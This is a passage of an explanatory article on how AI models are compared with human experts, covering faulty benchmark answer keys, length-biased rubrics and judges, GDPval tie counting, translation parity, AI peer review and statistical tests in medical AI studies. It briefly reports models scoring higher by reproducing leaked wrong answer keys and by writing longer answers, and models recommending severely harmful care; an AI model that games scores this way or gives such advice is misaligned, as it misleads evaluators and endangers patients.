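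| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Questions with a corrected problem or answer, original | The same questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

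The faulty questions had lowered every model's score by eight to twelve points but had not changed the models' ranking. The auditors used AI answers as evidence when repairing questions, so some corrected answer keys may favor answers that models tend to give, but human experts made the final decisions.

A knowledgeable person also loses points when the answer key is wrong. One computing question concerned a technique in which a fast model drafts text and a slower model accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often drafts are accepted when the same model does both jobs. The official answer was below 100%, because hardware introduces tiny rounding differences. In theory the rate is exactly 100%, because the two sets of probabilities are identical, and an expert who gave that answer lost the point.

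As with SuperGLUE, a model can learn to reproduce wrong answer keys, which can reverse a ranking. Let *f* be the share of wrong keys. An expert who can correctly answer a share *a* of the questions scores *a*(1 − *f*). A model that can correctly answer a share *m*, and reproduces a share *r* of the wrong keys because they leaked into its training data, scores *m*(1 − *f*) + *rf*. With 18% wrong keys, an expert who can correctly answer 90% of the questions scores 74%, while a model that can correctly answer 85% and reproduces half of the wrong keys scores 79%. On Humanity's Last Exam, models scored so low on the faulty questions that they had evidently not learned most of the wrong keys.

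### Finding wrong keys without experts

Expert audits are expensive, so researchers now look for questions on which several models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder, who ran twelve models on 5,406 MMLU questions. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong key, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of the cases the researchers resolved. The 63 wrong keys make up a little over 1% of the questions tested, a far smaller share than in Humanity's Last Exam.

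Agreement among models is weaker evidence elsewhere, because models make the same mistakes. On MMStar, a set of questions about images, *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with about 26% expected by chance. In the medical exam questions of *From Small to Large*, at least eight of twelve models agreed on an answer other than the official one for 94 of the questions that every model missed. An auditor and a second reviewer, who was told to defend the official answer, both rejected it in 59 of these cases. An AI model did the audit, so a few of those verdicts may also be wrong. Removing all 125 questions that failed the audit barely changed the ranking and raised every model's score by two or three points, which matters only if a model's lead over physicians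 is about that small.

Benchmarks for AI agents often replace the answer key with a program that inspects the finished work. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu and colleagues found that some of these benchmarks scored agents too high and others too low. One customer-service benchmark counted empty responses as successes, which inflated scores by 38%. In OSWorld, which tests how well agents operate a computer, websites had changed since the checks were written, so scores on the web browser tasks were 28% too low. Unit tests for software can also pass code that a project's maintainers would reject.

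### Why long answers collect points

An answer key needs a single right answer, and much professional work doesn't have one. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of conversations about health, uses rubrics instead. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and assigned each criterion between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points available.

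Suppose a man with crushing chest pain asks what to do. The rubric gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance and 5 each for telling him not to drive, explaining possible causes, listing further warning signs, and asking about his medicines. A doctor who writes "Call an ambulance now. Don't drive yourself" earns 15 of 30 points, or 50%. A model that writes a full page can earn all 30. The patient should do the same thing either way, and he'll find the instruction faster in the doctor's reply. A rubric can deduct points for burying the urgent advice, but only if its writer thought to include that penalty.

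A rubric should reward completeness when the reader is a layperson who needs an explanation and may not know what to ask next. But a specialist writing to a colleague leaves out what the colleague already knows, and deciding what to leave out takes skill. Experts who don't know that the rubric rewards completeness write the note they would write at work and lose points for it. A fairer test would tell both the experts and the AI who the reader is and give them the same length limit.

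Length sways judges even without a rubric. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) examined a benchmark in which a language model compares two answers. One version of GPT-4 competed against its own standard answers, so it should have won about half the time. Instructions to be verbose raised its win rate to 64.3%, and instructions to be concise lowered it to 22.9%. After a statistical correction for length, the win rates ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. A professional who writes tersely could likewise lose to a model because the professional's answer is shorter.

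### What "win or tie" means in GDPval

In GDPval, the OpenAI benchmark of office work described earlier, graders choose which work they prefer without knowing who or what produced it. OpenAI chose nine large sectors of the US economy, then selected mainly digital occupations within them that account for a large share of total pay, such as accountants, lawyers and nurses. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work, such as a spreadsheet, a legal brief or a set of slides. The tasks took the experts about seven hours on average.

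Other professionals from the same occupation compare the human product with the model's and rate the model's as better, as good or worse. The headline figure is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties. Parity on this measure lies above 50%. If two equally good experts competed and graders called a share *t* of the comparisons a tie, each expert would win half of the rest, so each would have a win-or-tie rate of

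(1 − *t*)/2 + *t* = 50% + *t*/2

When a fifth of the comparisons are ties and ties count in the model's favor, a model that wins as often as it loses scores 60%. The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%, so it was still behind the professionals.

Later models are clearly ahead. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons, and in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 won or tied 83%. A model that scores 83% loses 17% of comparisons, so it wins more often than it loses unless nearly two-thirds are ties. Stricter treatment of ties would shrink that lead but would be very unlikely to remove it. OpenAI would do better to publish wins and ties separately, because a model that wins 10% of the time and ties 60% gets the same score as one that wins 65% and ties 5%.

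Appearance affects these preferences. In the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Layout is part of the job when a client has to read the slides, but a grader who doesn't check the calculations may prefer a well-formatted spreadsheet even if its total is wrong. A win rate also counts a slightly weaker memo and a dangerous piece of medical advice as one loss each.

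GDPval's largest omission is the work that comes before and after a first draft. The request contains what the worker needs to know, and the model delivers its product once. The model never has to question a vague client, notice over several weeks that the assignment has changed, or revise after criticism. OpenAI tested part of this by shortening the requests so that models had to work out more of the context themselves, and GPT-5's results got worse. Claude showed a similar weakness in AppSci-Bench, where it drew far fewer requirements out of simulated customers than people did. GDPval's current scores are strong evidence that models can produce a well-specified document at a professional standard, but much weaker evidence that they can do everything a professional does in a week.

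### How machine translation lost its parity claim

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system translated news from Chinese into English as well as people did. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan, Aue and colleagues asked bilingual crowd workers to rate translated sentences from 0 to 100. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of machine and professional translations, and they found no such difference. They also published the translations, which let other researchers judge the same texts again.

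Läubli, Sennrich and Volk did so within months, in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). They made two changes, using professional translators as judges and showing some of them whole articles instead of single sentences. The judges compared the human and machine versions for adequacy (whether the meaning was right) and fluency (whether the English read well):

| What the translators judged | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
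|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The first row is consistent with Microsoft's finding. Even professional translators showed no significant preference for the human version when they judged the meaning (adequacy) of isolated sentences. They preferred it for adequacy only when they judged whole documents, where a reader can see that a name has changed between paragraphs or that a pronoun refers to the wrong person. For fluency, they preferred the human version even in isolated sentences.

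*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found another problem with the test. About half of the "Chinese" source texts had been written in English and translated into Chinese for the test. Translated prose tends to be simpler and more regular than original prose, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. On the texts originally written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better than the machine translations. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the two than non-experts did.

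This evidence shows that a parity claim can depend on the judges' expertise and on how much of the work they see. Microsoft's 2018 result supported parity on single sentences rated by bilingual crowd workers, while the headline was about translation in general. The system is long out of date, so the evidence doesn't show that people still translate better than AI.

### Language models as judges

Professional judges are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to apply rubrics or choose between answers. OpenAI built an automatic grader for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. These rates are close enough for the grader to be useful in rough comparisons, but a grader with this level of average agreement can still consistently favour either the human or the AI answers.

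AI judges may apply different criteria from human experts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined whether models had solved hard science problems by legitimate reasoning or had reached the right answer some other way. An answer key gives full marks in both cases. Two of the AI judges, from Google and Anthropic, agreed on 92.5% of a sample of 300 solutions. But where AI judges and human experts disagreed, the AI judges tended to assess whether the text looked like a derivation, while the experts checked whether its crucial steps had been carried out. High agreement between two AI judges is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

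Tests of AI judges also contain errors in their answer keys. JudgeBench measures how well models pick the correct one of two answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced several of its errors to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The makers of MMLU-Pro had used a language model to increase the number of options from four to ten, but some of the new "wrong" options were defensible, so judges lost points for choosing them.

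### The Harvard referee study

Peer review, in which researchers criticise a colleague's paper before publication, has no reliable answer key. When the NeurIPS conference on machine learning sent some papers to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) therefore used an AI judge to compare AI and human reviews directly.

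King and Worthington got their human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well for detailed comments on drafts. The study covers 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews. King and Worthington chose a judge from another company so that no model would grade reviews by a model from the same company.

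Judges sometimes favour whichever text they see first, so GPT-5.5 compared every pair in both orders. As Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, explains, a review counted as the winner only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. A judge that always chose the first text would thus have produced no winners at all. People also rated some of the reviews:

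| Judge | What the judge read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Both reviews | AI preferred in 132 of 134 pairs, no consistent choice in 2 |
| GPT-5.5, later check | Both reviews and the manuscript | AI preferred in at least 132 of 134 pairs |
| Three former journal editors | Both reviews, for ten pairs | AI preferred in 26 of 30 judgments |
| Authors of the manuscripts | Only the human review | 65 of 74 rated its quality high or very high |

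The authors' ratings show that the human reviews were good, which makes them a strong baseline. The authors did not rate the AI's reviews, so the ratings can't show which were better.

The AI's lead held up under most of the obvious corrections. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, notes that it remained among reviews of similar length and after King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, so long, fluent prose doesn't explain the result. The AI reviews were also more accurate. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that a check against the manuscripts counted errors in 57 of 1,039 assessments of the AI's claims (5.5%) and 152 of 956 assessments of the human reviewers' claims (15.9%). That check used the AI reviews written without web search. EconoTimes also found that one figure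 in the paper appears to show 134 wins instead of 132, but the difference doesn't change the conclusion.

Critics have focused on the judges. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, objects that a language model generated the dimensions used to compare the reviews, and that nobody checked them against dimensions chosen by people. This objection weakens the results for individual areas such as methods and framing more than it weakens the editors' overall choices. Erz also notes that nearly all of the papers were quantitative.

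Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, argues that AI models think alike, so a judge from another company is not truly independent. Rewriting the human reviews in AI style keeps a shared taste in wording from affecting the judgment, but GPT-5.5 and Claude might also consider the same criticisms important. The editors could have corrected for that if they had read the manuscripts. Someone who hasn't read a manuscript can tell whether a criticism is clear and plausible, but will often miss that it is irrelevant. The crowd workers who judged isolated sentences in 2018 similarly lacked context. GPT-5.5 saw the manuscripts in the later check, but no human judge saw both the manuscripts and the two reviews.

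Authors know their own papers best, but studies that ask them to judge reviews give mixed results. Li cites one in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. In the largest test, the AI conference AAAI-26 added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of nearly 23,000 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and conference officials, who preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. According to Li, the most common complaints were that the AI reviews judged the big picture poorly, nitpicked and were too long. Li concludes that AI reviews generally do not match human ones when authors or reviewers do the judging, which is hard to reconcile with the AAAI survey. He acknowledges that authors may favour whichever review asks less of them, but that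 bias should work against an AI's long lists of criticisms.

Specialists who judged individual criticisms also found AI and human reviewers more closely matched. In CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, 45 scientists assessed each point in human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals for correctness, significance and evidence. When each review was scored as a whole, GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. This result and Harvard's can both be right, because the best of a paper's reviewers is a higher standard than Harvard's single paid referee, and GPT-5.2 is older than Opus 4.8.

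King and Worthington's evidence supports the claim that AI feedback on social science drafts is more accurate than good paid feedback and that readers prefer it. They did not track whether the feedback led authors to improve their papers, or test how well AI helps an editor decide what to publish. To find out whether AI feedback improves papers more than human feedback does, researchers could randomly assign authors a human or an AI review. Specialists who don't know which review each author received could then compare the revised papers with the originals.

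## What "matches" and "beats" require statistically

Even when the scoring is fair, a model's lead over experts can be due to chance. A model that beats a group of doctors on one set of cases might lose to other doctors, or to the same doctors on other cases. Every comparison between AI and experts uses a sample of items and a sample of people, and the smaller sample usually limits the conclusions the result can support.

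### Items and people are both samples

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. A score estimates how well the model would do on that population. When answers are right or wrong, a score *s* on *n* questions has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%.

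*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formulas tend to give error bars that are far too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. In the extreme case where a model answers six out of six questions correctly, they give a standard error of zero. Yet a model that is right only 60% of the time would get all six right about once in 21 attempts.

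Items that share a source carry less information than the same number of independent items. If each source supplies *m* items and results on items from the same source have a correlation of ρ, then *n* items are worth about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of the same school arithmetic problems. The correlation was about 0.74, so 100 problems made from ten templates are worth about 13 independent problems. Across repeated draws of such sets, one model's scores had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 points for sets made from 100 templates. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the correlation, contained the model's true score only 51% of the time.

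People add a second source of error. Suppose a model's lead over physicians varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the physicians' ability varies with a standard deviation of 15. With *n* cases and *p* physicians, the standard error of the average lead is roughly

√(20²/*n* + 15²/*p*)

With six cases, the standard error is 8.4 points with 50 physicians and still 8.2 with 5,000. The extra physicians provide thousands more answers, but all about the same six cases, so they add almost no information about how the model would do on a seventh. Likewise, with only two physicians, the standard error stays above 10 points however many cases they read.

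Psychologists call this mistake the fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that the psycholinguist Herbert Clark used in 1973. One researcher picks some nouns and verbs, tests many people, and finds a significantly larger value for the nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significantly larger value for the verbs. Each result is sound for the words tested, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general. The US Food and Drug Administration often recommends studies in which many clinicians read many cases. *G4 & the balanced metric family* gives the differences between clinicians as the reason to include many of them.

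### Six experiments on one family of models

A study of OpenAI's o1 models, which newer models have since replaced, shows how much the two samples matter. It appeared in December 2024 as a preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). *Science* published the final version in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). That version has six experiments. The last column of the table gives κ, which measures agreement between two graders, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

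| Task | Cases | Physicians or other clinicians | Main result | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing difficult published cases | 143, of which 101 had a physician baseline | 20, from an earlier study | Right diagnosis in o1-preview's list in 78.3% of all cases; ahead of physicians on the 101 | 0.66 |
| Writing up the reasoning in teaching cases | 20 | Senior physicians and residents, from an earlier study | Perfect marks for 78 of 80 answers by o1-preview, 28 of 80 by senior physicians, 16 of 72 by residents | 0.89 |
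| Deciding how to manage a patient | 5 | 92, from an earlier study | Median 89% for o1-preview, 34% for physicians without AI | 0.71 |
| Diagnosing unpublished vignettes | 6 | 50, from an earlier study | Median 97% for o1-preview, 74% for physicians without AI | 0.42 |
| Estimating the probability of disease | 5 | 553, from an earlier study | Similar to GPT-4; clinicians' estimates varied much more | – |
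| Second opinions on emergency patients | 76 | 2, newly tested | At triage, 67.1% right for o1, 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians | 0.51 |

In five of the six experiments, the clinicians are historical controls, whose answers came from earlier studies. Brodeur and colleagues gave the model the same cases and reused the scoring methods. This makes it easier to get a baseline of hundreds of people, but the model's answers were marked on a separate occasion from the clinicians'. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the text of a letter to *Science*, allenlimd objects that graders' standards can drift between studies. On the six diagnostic vignettes, the graders had only the model's new answers to mark, so they could not be blind to the source. Their agreement was also only moderate, and a slightly generous pair of graders would have added to the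 model's lead.

The emergency experiment avoided these problems. The researchers randomly selected patients who had been admitted through a Boston hospital's emergency department over two weeks. o1, GPT-4o and two internists each listed up to five possible diagnoses from the records as they stood at three stages (triage by a nurse, assessment by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care). Software put all the lists in the same format and spelled out abbreviations, and a physician who compared 100 lists before and after found one error. Two other physicians marked the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

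These graders gave identical marks only 54% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Because they could not tell the lists apart, their inconsistency would be more likely to blur a real difference than to create a false one. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation "exemplary" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, and that praise is fair for the blinded experiment.

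### A 20-point lead and a 48-point lead

On the six diagnostic vignettes, Brodeur and colleagues estimate that o1-preview scored 20.2 points higher than physicians without AI, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 40.9. The 50 physicians completed a total of 244 vignettes, about half with GPT-4's help, but there were only six different vignettes and the model answered each one once. The data are compatible with a lead of about 40 points and, barely, with no lead, so they do not establish superhuman performance. They also do not support the article's statement that the model performed "comparably" to the physicians, since the best estimate is a lead of 20 points.

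The management experiment had one fewer vignette but a much firmer result. In the preprint's revised version, the lead over physicians without AI was 49.0 points, with an interval from 31.7 to 66.3. A lead this large can be distinguished from zero even with very few cases. In a simple *t*-test on five case averages, the standard deviation of the lead between cases would have to reach about 39 points before the interval included zero.

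In *Science* the lead is 48.4 points and the interval is much narrower, from 38.3 to 58.5. The number of vignettes had not changed. The researchers had run the model three times on each vignette instead of once, and the interval shrank by a factor of 1.7, close to the √3 that three times as many independent answers would give. Miller's formula for the variance of a score shows what repeated runs can achieve:

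variance = (variance between questions + variance between runs/*K*)/*n*

Here *K* is the number of runs per question. More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, where questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, unlimited runs would remove two-thirds of the variance, and only more questions could reduce the rest. The narrower interval is therefore a more precise estimate of how o1-preview performs on these five vignettes, but it adds no evidence about other patients.

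Statistical tests also don't establish what the 48 points measure. According to allenlimd, one question in the management rubric spreads 19 points over 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary tests, so it favours long answers. The lead on this rubric is real, but it probably overstates the difference in judgment.

### Testing a nine-case lead

The preprint reported 79 emergency cases. At triage, o1 had the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 52 of them (65.8%), and the two physicians had it in 43 (54.4%) and 38 (48.1%). Since o1 and the physicians read the same cases, the right test is a paired one. Cases that both sides got right, or both got wrong, don't help to separate them. McNemar's test uses only the discordant cases, where one side was right and the other wrong. If the model alone was right in *b* cases and the physician alone in *c*, the test statistic is

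(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*)

and the difference is significant at the 5% level when this exceeds 3.84. Against the better physician, *b* − *c* is 9, so the statistic is 81/(*b* + *c*). It passes 3.84 only if there were at most 21 discordant cases, for example 15 that o1 alone got right and 6 that the physician alone got right. The exact version of the test allows 17, and the version with a continuity correction allows 15.

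The totals don't show how many cases were discordant. If the physician's success on a case were unrelated to the model's, we would expect about 38 discordant cases, and a nine-case lead would have a *p*-value of about 0.15. The real number is probably lower, because some cases are hard for everyone. But the lead would be significant only with 21 or fewer discordant cases, which means o1 and the physician would have to be both right or both wrong on at least 58 of the 79 cases. The 14-case lead over the other physician is safer, since it would be significant with up to 50 discordant cases.

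In the published version, o1 was right in 51 of 76 cases and the physicians in 42 and 38, so its lead over the better physician is still nine cases. Brodeur and colleagues used a different method, a mixed-effects logistic regression, and report significant differences at triage and at the emergency physician's assessment. At admission, o1 was right in 62 cases and the physicians in 60 and 53. A two-case lead cannot reach significance at the 5% level under McNemar's test, even if those two cases were the only ones where either o1 or the physician was right and the other was wrong.

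allenlimd takes the shrinking gap to mean that the AI's advantage fades as information accumulates, and calls o1 "equivalent" to the physicians at admission. The first reading is plausible but unproven, because a lead can drop from nine cases to two partly by chance. The second is wrong about one of the two physicians, who was nine cases behind, and untested for the other.

No statistical test can fix the other sample, which has only two physicians. Their scores at triage differed by four or five cases, about half of the model's lead over the better one. The result is decent evidence that o1 gave better lists of diagnoses than these two specialists, but weak evidence about physicians in general. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported 67% for the model and 55% "for physicians", although the 55% was one physician's score. Thirty physicians reading a few dozen cases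 each would have been a much better sample and involved about the same kind of work.

### From "superhuman" to "outperformed"

The wording of the claim changed more than the numbers did. The December 2024 preprint had "superhuman" in its title, but its abstract reported improvements in diagnosis and management and none in estimating probabilities or in diagnosis at triage in the teaching cases. The June 2025 revision added the emergency patients and claimed superhuman ability in every experiment, including the six vignettes where the interval contained zero.

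*Science* published the study without "superhuman" in the title or abstract, but the abstract still states that "in all experiments, the LLM outperformed physician baselines". For the diagnostic vignettes, this is defensible as a description of average scores but not as a statistical conclusion. In the teaching cases, o1-preview's lists included a median of 92% of the diagnoses that are too dangerous to miss, which was not significantly more than the physicians' lists included. According to the article's limitations section, gains over earlier models were not robust on either measure. JMIR reported that the model "matched or exceeded human performance" at each stage of the emergency experiment, although nobody had tested for a match.

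### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

A non-significant result means that the data do not clearly show a difference, which can happen because the two sides are equally good or because the study was too small to tell. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call confusing these two cases one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 67% of them, the conclusion rested on a non-significant test for a difference.

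*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists' Support* reports no significant difference between any model and any group of physicians on questions about breast cancer. Senior physicians averaged 2.81, the weakest model 2.35 and the strongest 3. If the lack of a significant difference meant a match, both the weakest and strongest models would have matched the senior physicians.

To show that a model is no worse than experts, researchers need a non-inferiority test. Before collecting data, they set a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept. According to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, medical researchers usually base the margin on clinical considerations and earlier data. The test assumes that the model is worse by more than the margin, and the model passes only if the data contradict that assumption. This means the whole confidence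 interval for the difference (model minus experts) must lie above the negative margin. An equivalence test adds an upper limit, and the interval must fit between the two limits. Researchers usually run a one-sided test at each limit, which is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits between them.

The next table applies a five-point margin to two results from Brodeur and colleagues and two from *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025), which combined studies of generative AI published up to June 2024. Nobody fixed the margin in advance, so the table only illustrates the logic and is not a valid test.

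| Comparison | AI's lead in points (95% interval) | Is the AI better? | Is it at most 5 points worse? | Are they within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and physicians, management | 48.4 (38.3 to 58.5) | Yes | Yes | No |
| o1-preview and physicians, diagnostic vignettes | 20.2 (−0.4 to 40.9) | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |
| Older models and non-expert physicians | −0.6 (−15.7 to 14.5) | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
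| Older models and expert physicians | −15.8 (−27.1 to −4.4) | No | Not shown | Not shown |

Of the four comparisons, the one with non-experts looks most like a tie but is the least informative, because the models could have been anywhere from 15 points worse to 14 points better. The difference on the diagnostic vignettes is also not significant, but that result would qualify o1-preview as non-inferior, though not as better, at least for those six cases.

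Showing a match takes a lot of data. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared five physicians with six models on 90 exam-style questions. The physicians got 85.6% right and the models, taken together, 94.4%, with a *p*-value of .08. The researchers warn that this result does not establish equivalence. When planning the study, they assumed that one side would be right and the other wrong on 30% of questions, and they say that 90 questions could reliably detect only a difference of at least 14 or 15 points. Under the same assumption, a study would need about 940 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that a model exactly as good as the physicians is at most five points worse.

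*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a ChatGPT model with two intensive care specialists, using a non-inferiority margin set in advance. The task was to predict which patients with a burst brain aneurysm would later lose blood flow to part of the brain. The model passed the non-inferiority test in all three phases of treatment. But it had given exact probabilities while the specialists chose among four categories, and when the researchers converted its answers to the same categories, it no longer passed in the first phase. Setting a margin in advance prevents researchers from choosing one to fit their results, but it doesn't correct for unequal test conditions or for having only two specialists in the comparison.

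A model can fail to match people by being too consistent. *AltRA-Test* (2026) is a non-inferiority test for replacing human annotators, the people who label data, with a language model. In its equivalence version, a model also fails if it raises agreement within a panel by more than the margin. The equivalence version is the right test when the labels should reflect how much people disagree.

### What an average hides

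If three people score 80, 80 and 20 on an exam, a model that scores 70 beats their average of 60 but only one of the three people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses this example to argue for reporting how many individuals a model outperforms. The same problem occurs in real data. Takita and colleagues found no significant difference overall between models and physicians, but the physicians included both non-experts, who scored about the same as the models, and experts, who scored 15.8 points higher. Those models are now obsolete, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current AI, but any average over "physicians" still depends on how many experts it includes.

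Averages also hide variation between runs. A model with 80% accuracy might always get the same 80% of questions right, or it might get every question right four times out of five. A user can learn to avoid the first model's weak spots but can't predict where the second will fail. The leading models on Google's Humanity's First Exam fell between these extremes, missing certain questions some of the time. This variation can also mislead researchers. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing models, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Lowering a model's randomness setting is a poor remedy because, as Miller points out, it changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between runs into variation between questions. Physicians' answers would also vary somewhat from day to day, but researchers in the studies described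 here did not repeat the questions to measure this.

The most serious omission is rare, severe errors. Like the rule that always gives the typical answer, a model can outscore experts and still do more harm. Brodeur told TechTarget that a model might name the right diagnosis but also suggest unnecessary tests that expose the patient to harm. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists a benchmark called NOHARM, built from 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. In the worst result among 31 language models, 22.2% of cases included recommendations with the potential for severe harm. The models' safety was only moderately related to their scores on other benchmarks.

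Small studies cannot rule such errors out. If a model made no severe error in 76 cases, its true rate could still be as high as 3.9%, because a model with that rate would have a 5% chance of making none in 76 cases. In general, *n* cases without an error rule out rates above about 3/*n*. Showing that severe errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases without any, and showing that the model is safer than physicians also requires knowing the physicians' rate. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, notes that the emergency study did not analyse where or for whom the model fails. The study had 25 missed diagnoses at triage, which was enough to describe the failures but too few to compare the model's error rates reliably across groups of patients.

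## Medicine: from test scores to patient care

When researchers compare AI models directly with physicians, the models now usually score higher. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a July 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight such comparisons, and the AI outperformed the physicians in all of them. Several of the studies report more than one result, so the table below gives one from each.

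| Task | Physicians | Physicians' score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning through six written cases | 50 | 74% | 92% |
| Deciding how to manage five written cases | 92 | 35.7% | 43.7% |
| Listing ten possible diagnoses for journal cases | 20 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Naming the diagnosis after a text chat with an actor | 20 | 66% | 78% |
| The same with skin photographs and heart tracings, three guesses allowed | 19 | 68% | 80% |
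| Planning treatment at the first of several visits by an actor | 21 | 72% | 95% |
| Second opinions on emergency patients at triage | 2 | 55.3% (the better one) | 67.1% |
| Diagnosing emergency patients from hospital records | 10 | 78.1% | 87.8% |

The eight results are not fully independent. All three studies with actors come from Google, and the physicians in them worked through an unfamiliar text chat. In their other experiments, Brodeur and colleagues, who ran the triage study, reused the cases and physicians from the first two rows. In the last study, every patient had one of only eight conditions. The simulated patients' answers came from discharge summaries, which hospitals write once they know the diagnosis, so some answers may have hinted at it.

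Still, eight wins on such different tasks are hard to attribute to chance. The newest models date from around the start of 2025, so the table probably understates what current AI would score. The main limitation is that none of the AI systems looked after a patient. Seven studies used written cases, actors or simulations, and the triage study used real patients' records without affecting their care.

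### What physicians gained from the same models

A hospital that buys an AI model usually gives it to its doctors, so the relevant measure is how well doctors do with it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), the trial in the first row of the table. In late 2023 they randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, or with those resources plus GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six unpublished cases based on real patients. For each case, the physician listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose one, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

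Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so a physician who pasted in each case with a good prompt and copied the answer would have outscored most of the others.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the interval does not rule out a modest benefit. It adds that nobody has tested the usual explanations, such as poor prompts or physicians who dismissed correct suggestions. Lack of practice is a plausible explanation, since only eight of the 50 physicians used a language model every week and eight had never used one. The researchers, by contrast, had refined their own prompt over several rounds.

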